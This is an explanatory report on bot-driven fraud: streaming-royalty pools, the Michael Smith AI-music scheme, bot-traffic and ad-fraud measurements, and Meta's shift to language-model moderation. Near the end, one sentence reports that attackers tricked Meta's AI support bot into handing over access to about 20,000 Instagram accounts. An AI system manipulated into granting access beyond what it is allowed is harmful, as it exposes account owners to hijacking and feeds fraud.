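Music streaming is the best-measured case of bots consuming machine-made content. A streaming service knows who uploaded a track, which account played it and what the service would have paid for the play. On the open web, several firms each hold only part of the equivalent information.

Most services do not pay a fixed price per play. They set aside part of each month's revenue for royalties and divide this pool by plays:

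track's pay = royalty pool × (track's plays ÷ all plays).

Suppose the pool is $1 million and the month has 200 million plays. Each play earns half a cent, and a singer with 100,000 plays receives $500. If a fraudster adds 10 million undetected fake plays, the same $1 million is split across 210 million plays, so each earns about 0.476 cents. The fraudster collects about $47,600 and the singer gets $476. The service pays out the same total and subscribers pay the same price, so the whole loss falls on other musicians.

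The pool also lets one account take out far more than it pays in. At half a cent per play, a bot that plays 636 songs a day generates about $95 in a 30-day month, from a subscription that might cost $11. The difference comes from other people's subscriptions. McEvoy reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, limits this with a cap of 1,000 plays per user, after which plays earn much less. If the cap applied to a month's listening, it would hold the bot to a little over $5. A service that split each subscriber's payment only among the songs that subscriber played would remove the gain, because no account could take out more than it paid in.

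### What Deezer measured

Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated music since the start of 2025. The table combines figures from its January 2026 announcement, Deezer (2026), with figures it released at other times, as reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The last column shows the number of other tracks these figures imply.

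| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

The number of other tracks has barely changed. At Deezer, at least, AI music has not yet reduced the amount of music that people upload, although the last column also includes any AI tracks that the detector missed.

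*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July 2026 that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads to Deezer for the first time. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement from October, gives the latest figures, which are nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day and more than half of uploads "on peak days". If other uploads are still around 95,000 a day, the average AI share is just under half.

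Deezer found that AI tracks receive between 1% and 3% of plays, and that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. Its January announcement qualified the 85% with "depending on the month", which some news reports left out. In November 2025, Deezer had put AI tracks at about 0.5% of plays, with up to 70% of those fake.

Multiplying AI-generated audio's share of all plays by the fraction of those plays that are fake gives the share of all listening that consists of bots playing AI-generated audio. Dividing that by 8%, the share of all plays detected as fraudulent, gives its share of all detected fraud.

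| AI share of plays | Fake share of those plays | Machine-made and machine-heard plays | Share of all fake plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% | 4% |
| 1% | 85% | 0.85% | 11% |
| 2% | 85% | 1.7% | 21% |
| 3% | 85% | 2.55% | 32% |

In the middle case, about one play in 60 is a bot listening to a machine-made track. These plays make up roughly a fifth of all fake plays. Even in the highest case, about two-thirds of fake plays go to tracks that Deezer does not class as AI-generated. Using the peak figure of 85% for the whole year probably overstates AI music's share of the fraud. Fraud is still far more concentrated in AI music, since fake plays make up only about 6% of listening to everything else in the middle case.

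The calculation counts only the fraud that Deezer caught. Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fake, so the 1.7% includes only failed attempts at the loop. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI music and fraud go together. Nobody has published a comparable series for a larger service to check it against.

Refusing to pay hasn't slowed the uploads, because a fraudster can send the same tracks to many services, and a track costs so little that one service's refusal hardly matters. Deezer is now cutting its own costs. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports that it no longer stores high-resolution versions of AI tracks, and Belfiore describes plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or have gone unplayed for months. Spotify removed more than 75 million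 spam tracks in a year, according to the law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026).

Some AI music does reach people. In April 2026 a computer-generated track topped the iTunes charts in the US, the UK and France, according to TechCentral.ie. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought that they had none. One track is a low threshold, but the finding suggests that AI music's share of listening may be higher on services that, unlike Deezer, recommend it.

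### The case of Michael Smith

The clearest example of the complete loop, in which someone did get paid, is the scheme of a North Carolina musician named Michael Smith. US prosecutors charged him in September 2024. His own arithmetic, which he emailed to himself in 2017, survives in the indictment. CMU's *New York District Attorney brings criminal charges against man* (2024) gives the details. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, and each bot played about 636 songs a day:

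52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day.

At half a cent a play, he expected to earn $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year. At 636 songs a day, each account would play one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, so he could increase plays only by adding accounts. The Record reports that at times he had as many as 10,000 active at once.

Smith was using bots before he had AI music. He had a small catalogue of his own, and he also tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, or to trade them for a share of royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. He needed more songs than this gave him, because a billion plays of one unknown song would have alarmed any streaming service. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company and a promoter, and together they produced hundreds of thousands of tracks, which he described to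 one of them as "instant music". Generated music was the cheapest way to give the bots something to play, since nobody had to like the songs or even hear them.

Smith wrote in February 2024 that his music had earned $12 million from more than 4 billion plays since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. The indictment alleged more than $10 million. When he pleaded guilty in March 2026, he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). Prosecutors said he put more than $1.3 million of royalties onto debit cards to pay for bot accounts.

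The fraudster's income of $8.1 million was about six times the $1.3 million he spent on accounts, so the streaming services would have had to withhold about 84% of what they paid him before he lost money on the accounts alone. The true threshold was lower, because he also had to pay for servers, sign-up labour and songs. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming services, did notice irregularities in his data and withheld its payments.

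Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for about four years. Smith's was the first US conviction for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), though a Danish court had already jailed a man for inflating the plays of 689 tracks. Smith's sentence is much shorter than the ten years Zhukov received for a scheme of similar size, but Smith pleaded guilty to a single count with a five-year maximum.

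Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on any artist, which the prosecution and music industry groups disputed. The figures give some support to both sides. Streaming revenue worldwide passed $20 billion in 2024, McEvoy reports, so taking out $1.2 million a year costs a musician who earns $10,000 about 60 cents. Nobody would notice a loss that small, but the full $1.2 million should have gone to other people.

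Industry-wide estimates are much larger and much less certain. Beatdapp, a company that detects streaming fraud, estimates the loss at about $2 billion a year, a tenth of all streaming revenue. For that to be right, fraudsters would have to be paid for a larger share of plays worldwide than the 8% that Deezer catches and doesn't pay for. This is possible if other services are bad at filtering out fake plays, but no public data show that they are.

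### From music to advertising

Fraudsters make the same calculation for ads as for songs, and they use machine-made content for the same reason. Methbot's operators needed pages to show ads on, just as Smith needed tracks for his bots to play. Generative AI now makes both nearly free, so an operator can spread fake traffic over many more pages or songs than before. However, most of the fraud Deezer detects still involves music that isn't AI-generated, so the effect may be limited so far.

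The greatest difference between music streaming and advertising is in who loses and whether they can find out. Fake plays don't spoil the music for subscribers, so they have no reason to cancel, and their fees keep going into the pool. The shoe company can roughly compare what it spends on ads with what it sells, and bid less when sales no longer justify the spending. Music streaming lacks this check, and for that reason alone a fraud rate measured in music could be too high for advertising.

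Some advertising money goes through pools, as YouTube's payments for Shorts do. If the ads beside fake views run and the advertiser pays, the advertiser loses first. If a fake view counts towards a creator's share but brings in no ad money, the other creators lose instead, as musicians do with fake plays. A filter on ad impressions would miss this second kind of fraud, so the platform also needs a filter on views.

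Fake views also cost much less to produce than fake plays. Smith paid for subscriptions, and his bots could play only a limited number of songs a day, while an account on Facebook or TikTok costs cents, has no monthly fee and can scroll past a video in a second or two. But fake views earn less. Half a cent a play is $5 per thousand, more than twice even the generous $2 rate for video views. Advertising could attract more or less fraud than music, depending on the platform, and we can't tell which from Deezer's percentages.

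## How much traffic and how many ad views are automated

No public figure directly measures what share of an advertiser's money is spent on bots. Firms publish the automated share of web requests, clicks or accounts, and these shares range from under 1% to well over half, mostly because firms count different things.

### Cloudflare's 57.5%

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic online. He had expected this in 2027. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% people. Cloudflare delivers web pages for millions of sites and protects them from attacks, so it can count the requests those sites receive. It also sells software that blocks bots.

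A *request* is a message asking a server for one file. Cloudflare's *Glossary* says the company scores each request and counts scores from 1 to 29 as bots and higher scores as people. A fraud bot that imitates a person well enough to score 30 or higher is therefore counted as human. By default, Cloudflare's public chart covers only requests for web pages, leaving out images, scripts and API calls, which are requests that programs make to each other for data.

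Counting every kind of request gives a much lower share. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's own data and puts bots at 34.8% of all requests in June 2026 and 35.5% in the third quarter. The share is lower because a person's browser also fetches pictures, fonts and scripts when it opens an article, while many crawlers fetch only the page. The two June figures are consistent if a person's page view generates about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's.

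Bots had already been in the majority before June 2026. Belson (2025), *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, reports that at the start of 2025 people made about 43% of page requests and bots made 57%, almost exactly the share that caused headlines in June 2026. By 2 December 2025 people were back up to 47%. The crossing may have looked sudden because Cloudflare's chart covered all types of request when Belson wrote, but now shows only page requests by default. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025) cites a 2017 study of nearly 17 billion visits to 100,000 sites, in which bots made more than half of the visits.

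The automated share seems to be growing. Bots made 29.6% of all requests in January 2026 and 36.2% in September. But part of September's rise was a single jump of about two percentage points on the 24th, which appeared on the same day in the US, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, since bot traffic is unlikely to rise overnight in unrelated countries at once.

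Figures for single countries are even weaker evidence of what their inhabitants do online. In June 2026 bots made 77% of requests from Singapore but 12% of those from Mexico, because Singapore has so many data centres. Belson reports that Amazon's and Google's cloud services alone produced a quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025.

### Imperva, Akamai and HUMAN

Imperva, a security firm owned by Thales, sells protection against bots. Its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at 53% of the total in 2025, up from 51% in 2024.

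Imperva measures only the websites and applications it defends, and it identifies bots with its own detection software. Its customers are a poor sample of the web because sites under frequent attack are more likely to buy protection. The bot attacks it records also have little to do with advertising. Financial companies received 24% of them in 2025, and 27% targeted APIs, which show no ads.

Akamai, which runs a delivery network like Cloudflare's and also sells bot protection, put bots at 42% of web traffic in June 2024. It classed 65% of those bots as malicious, which is about 27% of all traffic. Imperva's report from the same year put malicious bots at nearly a third of all traffic. The two firms observe different networks, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but they define malicious bots differently.

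HUMAN sells fraud detection to advertisers and online businesses. It checks more than two trillion interactions a day, using up to 2,500 signals for each. TechnologyChecker puts the automated share at "more than half of traffic by some measures", which is too vague to compare with the other estimates.

### Why a request isn't a person or an ad view

Request counts reveal little about how people browse. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) reports Prince's example of someone shopping for a camera, who might visit five websites, while an AI agent doing the same job might visit 5,000. If one of 1,000 shoppers used such an agent, it would make 5,000 visits and the other 999 people would make 4,995 between them. Bots would then make most of the visits, although 99.9% of the shoppers browsed for themselves.

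The agent in this example makes unusually many visits. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), the engineer Sandi Besen describes a research agent that makes about 20 searches for one question. If each search counts as a visit, 200 of the 1,000 shoppers would have to use such agents before bots made half of the visits. A 50% bot share could therefore mean that one person in five uses an agent, or one in a thousand.

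The count also doesn't measure time spent online. A person who watches videos in an app for an hour may not request any web pages. Google and Meta also deliver YouTube, Facebook and Instagram largely over their own networks, so Cloudflare can't count that traffic. Thubron notes that people still account for most of the time spent watching, scrolling and shopping.

Many automated requests produce no ad view. An ad normally appears only when the visitor's software runs the page's ad code, which a simple crawler that saves the text never does. Request counts also include attempts that fail to retrieve even the text. TechnologyChecker reports that sites answered 37% of crawler requests with an error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier.

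The operators of the busiest bots have no reason to fake ad views. Google sent 27% of the requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare has verified, Meta 17%, Anthropic 9% and OpenAI 6%. These companies mainly collect pages for search engines and AI systems. Bots could therefore request most of the pages on the web and still account for a small share of ad views.

### Ads shown to known bots

Measuring that smaller share is difficult because it requires identifying which viewers were bots. Adalytics, which analyses ad data for advertisers, avoided this problem in its March 2025 study by searching for ads in the records of three crawlers, where it knew every visit came from a bot. The records fill more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and cover over two million websites and seven years.

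None of the three crawlers exists to commit fraud. HTTP Archive loads millions of pages a month in Chrome, mostly to study how websites are built. It runs in Google's data centres and identifies itself as a bot. URLScan.io visits a web address when somebody submits it for a security check, and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third, which belongs to a company that Adalytics doesn't name, crawls about seven million sites a month. It also presents itself as an ordinary browser, and sometimes uses household internet connections.

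All three collected ads. The thousands of advertisers included Procter & Gamble, Pfizer, Visa and the US Army. Google served hundreds of thousands of ads for healthcare.gov, the US government's health-insurance site, to bots running in its own data centres. A Navy recruitment ad that URLScan received on MSN in June 2023 contained a reference to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service.

Adalytics could also test one detector directly. Integral Ad Science (IAS), a verification firm, sells publishers a tool that labels each visitor as valid or invalid, and the label is visible in the page's network traffic. The tool labelled HTTP Archive's bot as human on 17% of its visits between 2022 and 2024 (16% in the body of the study). It labelled URLScan's bot as human on 77% of its visits to more than 1,200 sites between 2019 and 2024.

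The tool's detection rate was about 83% for bots that announced themselves and 23% for bots that didn't. Its labels were also inconsistent within a single visit. When URLScan loaded a Swiss news page in 2022, the tool returned 57 labels, 40 for bot and 17 for human. HTTP Archive visited the Washington Post's site every month for 32 months, and the tool labeled it human in 22 of them.

Verification firms have little excuse for missing a bot that identifies itself, especially one on the industry's list of known crawlers. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* gives possible reasons from people in the industry. Selling platforms don't have to pass on the *user agent*, the text that identifies a browser or bot. A former IAS employee said the company ran its detection code on only half of the traffic. Firms may also use old lists of internet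 addresses, or hesitate to block data centres because some people browse through them with a VPN (a service that hides their real address).

Missing user agents can't fully explain the IAS result because, according to the former employee, a verification firm can read the user agent from its own network requests. Sampling doesn't explain it well either. A bot detection specialist told the magazine that once a filter has correctly identified a bot, it should recognise every later visit from that bot.

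Bots sometimes receive ads even when a detection tool correctly identifies them. In February 2023, IAS's tool identified URLScan as a bot on a quilting blog, but the bot still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry, a Nashville music venue. Some publishers screen for bots themselves. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal block any visitor that presents HTTP Archive's user agent, and The Arena Group, which runs Parade and other magazine sites, withholds ads from about 40% of its traffic.

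### DoubleVerify's reply, and the question of money

The verification firms rejected the study. DoubleVerify (2025) published a long response, arguing mainly that showing an ad to a bot does not mean charging the advertiser for it, because the Media Rating Council's rules require firms to remove such impressions from the count afterwards. Under those rules, filtering before the bid is optional.

DoubleVerify then reviewed the study's 115 published examples. It found no sign that its measurement was in use in 62 of them, and it no longer had records for another ten because they were too old. It matched the remaining 43 to its files and reported that it had removed all of them from the billable count.

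DoubleVerify also objected that more than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, which hides that it is a bot, although Adalytics had described its study as one of declared bots. The objection is fair for the examples but doesn't affect the 17% figure, which comes from HTTP Archive and concerns a competitor's tool. In *Adalytics*, AdExchanger's first report on the study, a publisher said that DoubleVerify's own publisher tools labelled URLScan visits as human 21% of the time.

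Whether removing bot traffic afterwards protects the shoe company depends on whose count the bill is based on. If the buying platform bills from its own count rather than DoubleVerify's, the company pays for the bots unless it asks for a refund. One buyer told AdExchanger they were unsure how accurate such refunds are. Google replied that it may deliberately let an ad run and filter the traffic afterwards, for instance to avoid alerting the bot's operator. Even with a full refund, the advertiser may have paid a fee for filtering before the bid.

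Adalytics's published results don't establish what advertisers lost. Adalytics writes that some clients' invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots, but it based those results on public crawler records, which contain no billing data. It says it does not estimate how many ads went to bots. The crawlers are also a tiny and unusual part of the audience, and an advertiser whose ads reached them thousands of times may have shown billions of others to people.

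DoubleVerify estimates that bots from the known lists and known data centres receive less than 1% of the impressions sold through automated auctions, and less than 0.03% when the advertiser turns on filtering before the bid. If that is right, an advertiser with no filter loses less than a cent per dollar to these bots. The estimate comes from a company defending its product, and it covers only the bots that are easiest to recognise.

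Bots built for fraud are more relevant to the loop, but these sources include only one direct test of how well filters catch them. In 2016 the consultant Shailin Dhar bought a website, filled it with stolen articles, paid a dealer to send it botnet traffic and installed several verification firms' tools to see what they caught. IAS's filter recognised 17% of the bots, and the dealer told Dhar that the usual rate was around 5%. A test of one website in 2016 isn't enough to know what filters catch today. But if a filter caught only 23%, as IAS's did with URLScan, the dishonest publisher in the earlier example would keep about $2.89 of its $3.75 per thousand fake impressions.

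Averages can also hide large differences between advertisers. A 2017 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, covered ten billion ads bought by 49 of its members over two months. Adalytics quotes the study as finding that one member had shown 37% of a campaign to bots.

### Invalid clicks in advertisers' accounts

Clicks are tied more directly to ad spending than impressions are, because each click normally has a price. Lunio, which sells protection against fake clicks, found that 4.08% of clicks on education companies' ads were invalid in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.42% in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds*, reports that the data cover Google, Meta and "native" ads, which imitate the articles around them. On a $5 million budget, 5.42% is $271,000 before any refunds.

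The rate rose to 9.3% on ads that companies aimed at searches for a competitor's name. Rivals clicking on each other's ads could explain the increase, as could harmless software that checks who is advertising under a company's name.

Refunds make these rates hard to convert into losses. Google doesn't charge for clicks that it recognises as invalid, and it gives credits for some that it finds after billing. Until recently, advertisers could see little of this. On 12 November 2026 Google introduced an Invalid Traffic Overview Card. It shows both the money saved and the credits issued, according to *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026). It also comes with reports for individual campaigns, according to *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026).

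Suppose the shoe company's monthly bill is $10,000, and the card shows $600 saved and $50 in credits. Google has then rejected about 6% of what it would otherwise have charged. The company still doesn't know how many bots got through, because a click from a bot that Google missed looks like any other click. A rise from $600 to $900 could mean more bots arrived or the filter improved.

The card could become more useful if many advertisers pooled their figures, because Google has published no overall rate. Sharma writes that Google has cut advertisers' exposure to invalid leads (fake enquiries from supposed customers) by an average of 30% in 2026, but gives no starting level, so the fall could be from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

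### Fake accounts in company filings

For social media, the main public source is the platforms' own filings. Meta estimated in its annual report for 2023 that false accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's monthly users, or more than 100 million accounts. Twitter, now X, estimated in its annual report for 2021 that fewer than 5% of its daily users who could see ads were false or spam accounts.

Both companies had staff review a sample of accounts to estimate these numbers, and both warned that the true number could be higher. Twitter's estimate became famous when Elon Musk disputed it while trying to withdraw from buying the company in 2022. Outsiders can't easily repeat such a review because they lack the private data that staff use, such as phone numbers and IP addresses.

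A small share of accounts can produce a large share of activity. If 4% of accounts are fake and each likes 24 times as many posts as a real user, half of all likes are fake. Fake-account figures miss hijacked accounts, which belong to real people, and include fake profiles that a person runs by hand.

### Where the billions come from

Estimates of the total lost to ad fraud go well beyond the measurements behind them. In 2025 Check My Ads, a campaign group that worked with Adalytics on its study, put the loss at about $84 billion a year without naming a source. DoubleVerify traced the number to Juniper Research, a company that sells market forecasts. Juniper's estimate was for 2023 and equaled 22% of online ad spending.

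Juniper's $84 billion figure for ad fraud is a model estimate, not a total of recorded losses. DoubleVerify points out that Juniper's definition covers deliberate, sophisticated fraud, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of bot traffic in general, which includes crawlers like HTTP Archive. Ad fraud also includes schemes that need no bots, such as charging for ads that never ran.

Juniper's earlier numbers give some idea of how uncertain its forecasts are. A 2019 Juniper study, as cited by the Association of National Advertisers in 2022, put the cost of fraud at $51 million a day and forecast that it would reach $100 billion a year by 2023. Losses would have had to grow from $18.6 billion a year by about 52% annually for four years. Juniper's later estimate for 2023 was $16 billion lower than the forecast. The World Federation of Advertisers, another trade body, had expected fraud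 to pass $50 billion only by 2025.

Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 5.58% for the first six months of 2026. Dividing the $25.3 billion in losses by that rate gives about $453 billion, roughly what the world spends on digital ads in half a year. Spider Labs, which sells fraud protection, therefore seems to have multiplied the fraud rate it detected by worldwide digital ad spending.

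That calculation treats Spider Labs' customers as typical, but companies that suspect fraud are more likely to hire a fraud firm, so the rate may be too high. It also seems to treat every invalid click as a loss. If platforms had already refused to charge for half of those clicks, the loss would be about $12.7 billion. However, the rate leaves out any bots that Spider Labs failed to notice, which would make it too low. The result is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. The 5.58% rate is much closer to Lunio's than to Juniper's 22%.

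For Juniper's estimate to be right, filters would have to miss several times as much fraud as they catch. That is possible, given Dhar's experiment, but Juniper's model isn't evidence for it. White Ops's estimate for Methbot was far higher than what prosecutors could prove, which is a reason to expect estimates like these to be too high.

### The measures side by side

The denominator of each figure in this table matters as much as the figure itself, and no row gives the share of advertising money that goes to bots.

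| Measure | Value | Date | Denominator | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot requests for pages at Cloudflare, from Tyson | 57.5% | June 2026 | Page requests to Cloudflare's customers | Bots fetch most pages on these sites |
| Bot requests of all kinds at Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker | 35.5% | July–September 2026 | All requests to the same customers | Automated demand on servers |
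| Automated traffic, from Imperva | 53% | 2025 | Traffic to sites and applications Imperva defends | Pressure on companies that buy protection |
| Akamai's bot traffic, from Adalytics | 42% | June 2024 | Web traffic, as Akamai measures it | A rough check on other networks |
| Declared bot that IAS labelled human, from Adalytics | 16–17% | 2022–2024 | IAS labels on HTTP Archive visits | One tool missed easy cases |
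| Undeclared bot that IAS labelled human, from Adalytics | 77% | 2019–2024 | IAS labels on URLScan visits | The same tool missed most harder cases |
| Known bots and data centres, from DoubleVerify | Under 1% | 2025 | Impressions sold in automated auctions | Easily recognised bots are a small cost |
| Lunio's invalid clicks, from Rijo | 5.42% | April–June 2026 | Clicks on education ads | The rate in one sector, before refunds |
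| Fraud rate, from Spider Labs | 5.58% | January–June 2026 | Ad activity that Spider Labs checks | A rough rate among its customers |
| False accounts on Facebook, from Meta's annual report | About 4% | Late 2023 | Monthly users | Number of accounts, but not their activity |
| False or spam accounts on Twitter, from its annual report | Under 5% | Late 2021 | Daily users who could see ads | The company's own estimate before its sale |
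| Juniper's ad-fraud losses, from DoubleVerify | $84 billion | 2023 | Worldwide online ad spending | A forecaster's model, and no measure of bots |

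## Automated moderation and what it catches

Counts of page requests and fake accounts don't show how a platform handles a bot's post. The loop stops if the platform's software removes the post, closes the account or ignores its likes. If the software does none of these, a harmless-looking post with a fake audience can earn money.

### From upload to appeal

When somebody uploads a picture, the platform usually starts by *matching* it against items that moderators have already banned, such as child-abuse images. Software computes a short code from the file and looks for the same or a similar code on a list of those items' codes. Matching takes little computation and makes few mistakes, but it finds only copies. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy on the list, so generated spam gets past this step more easily than recycled spam.

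Next the platform scores the post. A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, and estimates how likely a new post is to break a particular rule. A large language model can do the same job if the platform gives it the written rule along with the post.

The platform then compares the score with set *thresholds*. It might remove anything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest up. Stricter thresholds catch more rule-breaking posts but also remove more legitimate ones, and a platform that earns money from activity may prefer lax ones. The platform can also take milder action than removal, such as showing the post to fewer people or refusing to pay its creator.

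In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell the user what restriction it imposed, the facts and rule behind it, any use of automated means, and how to seek redress (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Meta lets people appeal unless there are extreme safety concerns, and restores posts it removed by mistake, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Appeals matter more to ordinary users than to mass posters, who can replace a 50-cent clip more easily than they can appeal its removal.

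### A harmless post with a fake audience

Platforms have separate rules for what a post contains and for whether the accounts and engagement around it are genuine. The picture of the boy with the sand sculpture breaks no content rule, so a classifier that examines the picture is right to approve it, however many bots have liked it. To catch the bots, the platform needs other evidence, such as when the accounts signed up, which devices they share and whether they always like the same posts.

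Meta enforces its rule on fake accounts separately, and describes many of the accounts it removes as "financially motivated" spam. Meta (2026), in a report for the EU's code on disinformation, says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Those totals exclude the millions of sign-ups it blocks every day. Fake accounts still made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth, so new ones arrived at least as fast as Meta removed them.

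Some operators run the sand-sculpture scheme on a large scale. In a September threat report, Meta (2026) described a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated engagement bait. Its operators used the bait to find victims for gift-card fraud, not to earn advertising money. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. Old accounts look less suspicious than new ones, so a filter that relies on account age creates a market for old, unused accounts.

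### The same filter with more bots

A filter's results depend on the share of posts that come from bots as well as on the filter's accuracy. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 5% of them from bots, and its filter catches 90% of the bot posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The table shows how the same filter's results change as the bot share rises.

| Bot share of uploads | Bot posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Human share of flagged posts | Bot share of what stays up |
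|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 810,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 48% |

At a 5% bot share, the filter flags 54,500 posts and about one in six comes from a person. At 50%, almost everything it flags comes from a bot, yet the feed is far worse, because users now meet a bot in one post out of eleven. The arithmetic behind the last column is

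bot posts left up per human post = bot posts uploaded per human post × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-flag rate).

If the bot share of posts rises from 5% to 50%, the number of bot posts per human post rises 19-fold. To keep the feed as clean as before, the filter would have to catch about 99.5% of bot posts, up from about 90%. If that required a threshold that also flags 10% of human posts, the platform would take down 50,000 of 500,000 human posts.

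The example also shows why a platform's own quality figures can mislead. *Precision*, the share of enforcement actions that are correct, rises from 83% to 99% in the example as the bots multiply, although the filter hasn't improved. Meta uses precision to measure excessive removals, and put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake, but precision doesn't measure how much Meta missed.

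### Meta hands review to language models

Meta has used AI to find spam and abuse for years, while contractors at companies such as Accenture reviewed posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced systems would take over much of that work over the next few years. It reported in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that, in early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old tools covered about 80 languages. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals against account closures.

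The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of that article, reports that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These shares exclude the many cases that older software already decided alone, so the automated share of all decisions is higher.

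MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that the plan includes advertisements. Meta's tools can therefore write the shoe company's ad, a Meta model can approve it, and Meta's recommendation system can place it beside an AI-generated picture that another model has approved.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have lost half their staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, the campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account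 takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is about six times the 2025 rate, but such a count also grows when more people know where to report a takedown.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It had given the Financial Times the same two figures in June. These gains are much smaller than the ones it advertised in March, which suggests that the March examples came from the categories where AI did best.

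Meta and its critics could both be right. Meta's systems could average a 13% gain and still do worse in some languages. If the 13% is per decision, Meta's total mistakes would still rise once the systems made about 15% more decisions than people had. Meta hasn't published the tests, although its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation, asked it to. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

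The Decoder reports that Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so cutting reviewers also leaves the models with fewer new decisions to learn from when spammers change tactics. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that AI "can only look backward", so a community still needs people to deliberate and hear appeals. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the measuring system misses the same content as the enforcement system, that content will not appear in the statistics.

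Failures in automated support can directly supply the loop with accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes how attackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A hijacked account has a real history and real friends, which makes its likes harder to recognise as fake.

### What the EU's database shows

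The EU requires large platforms to send their explanation for each restriction, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. The database has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026). Platforms also publish summary reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these reports with the database for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million database entries.

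The last two columns of the table should match, because both count actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms.

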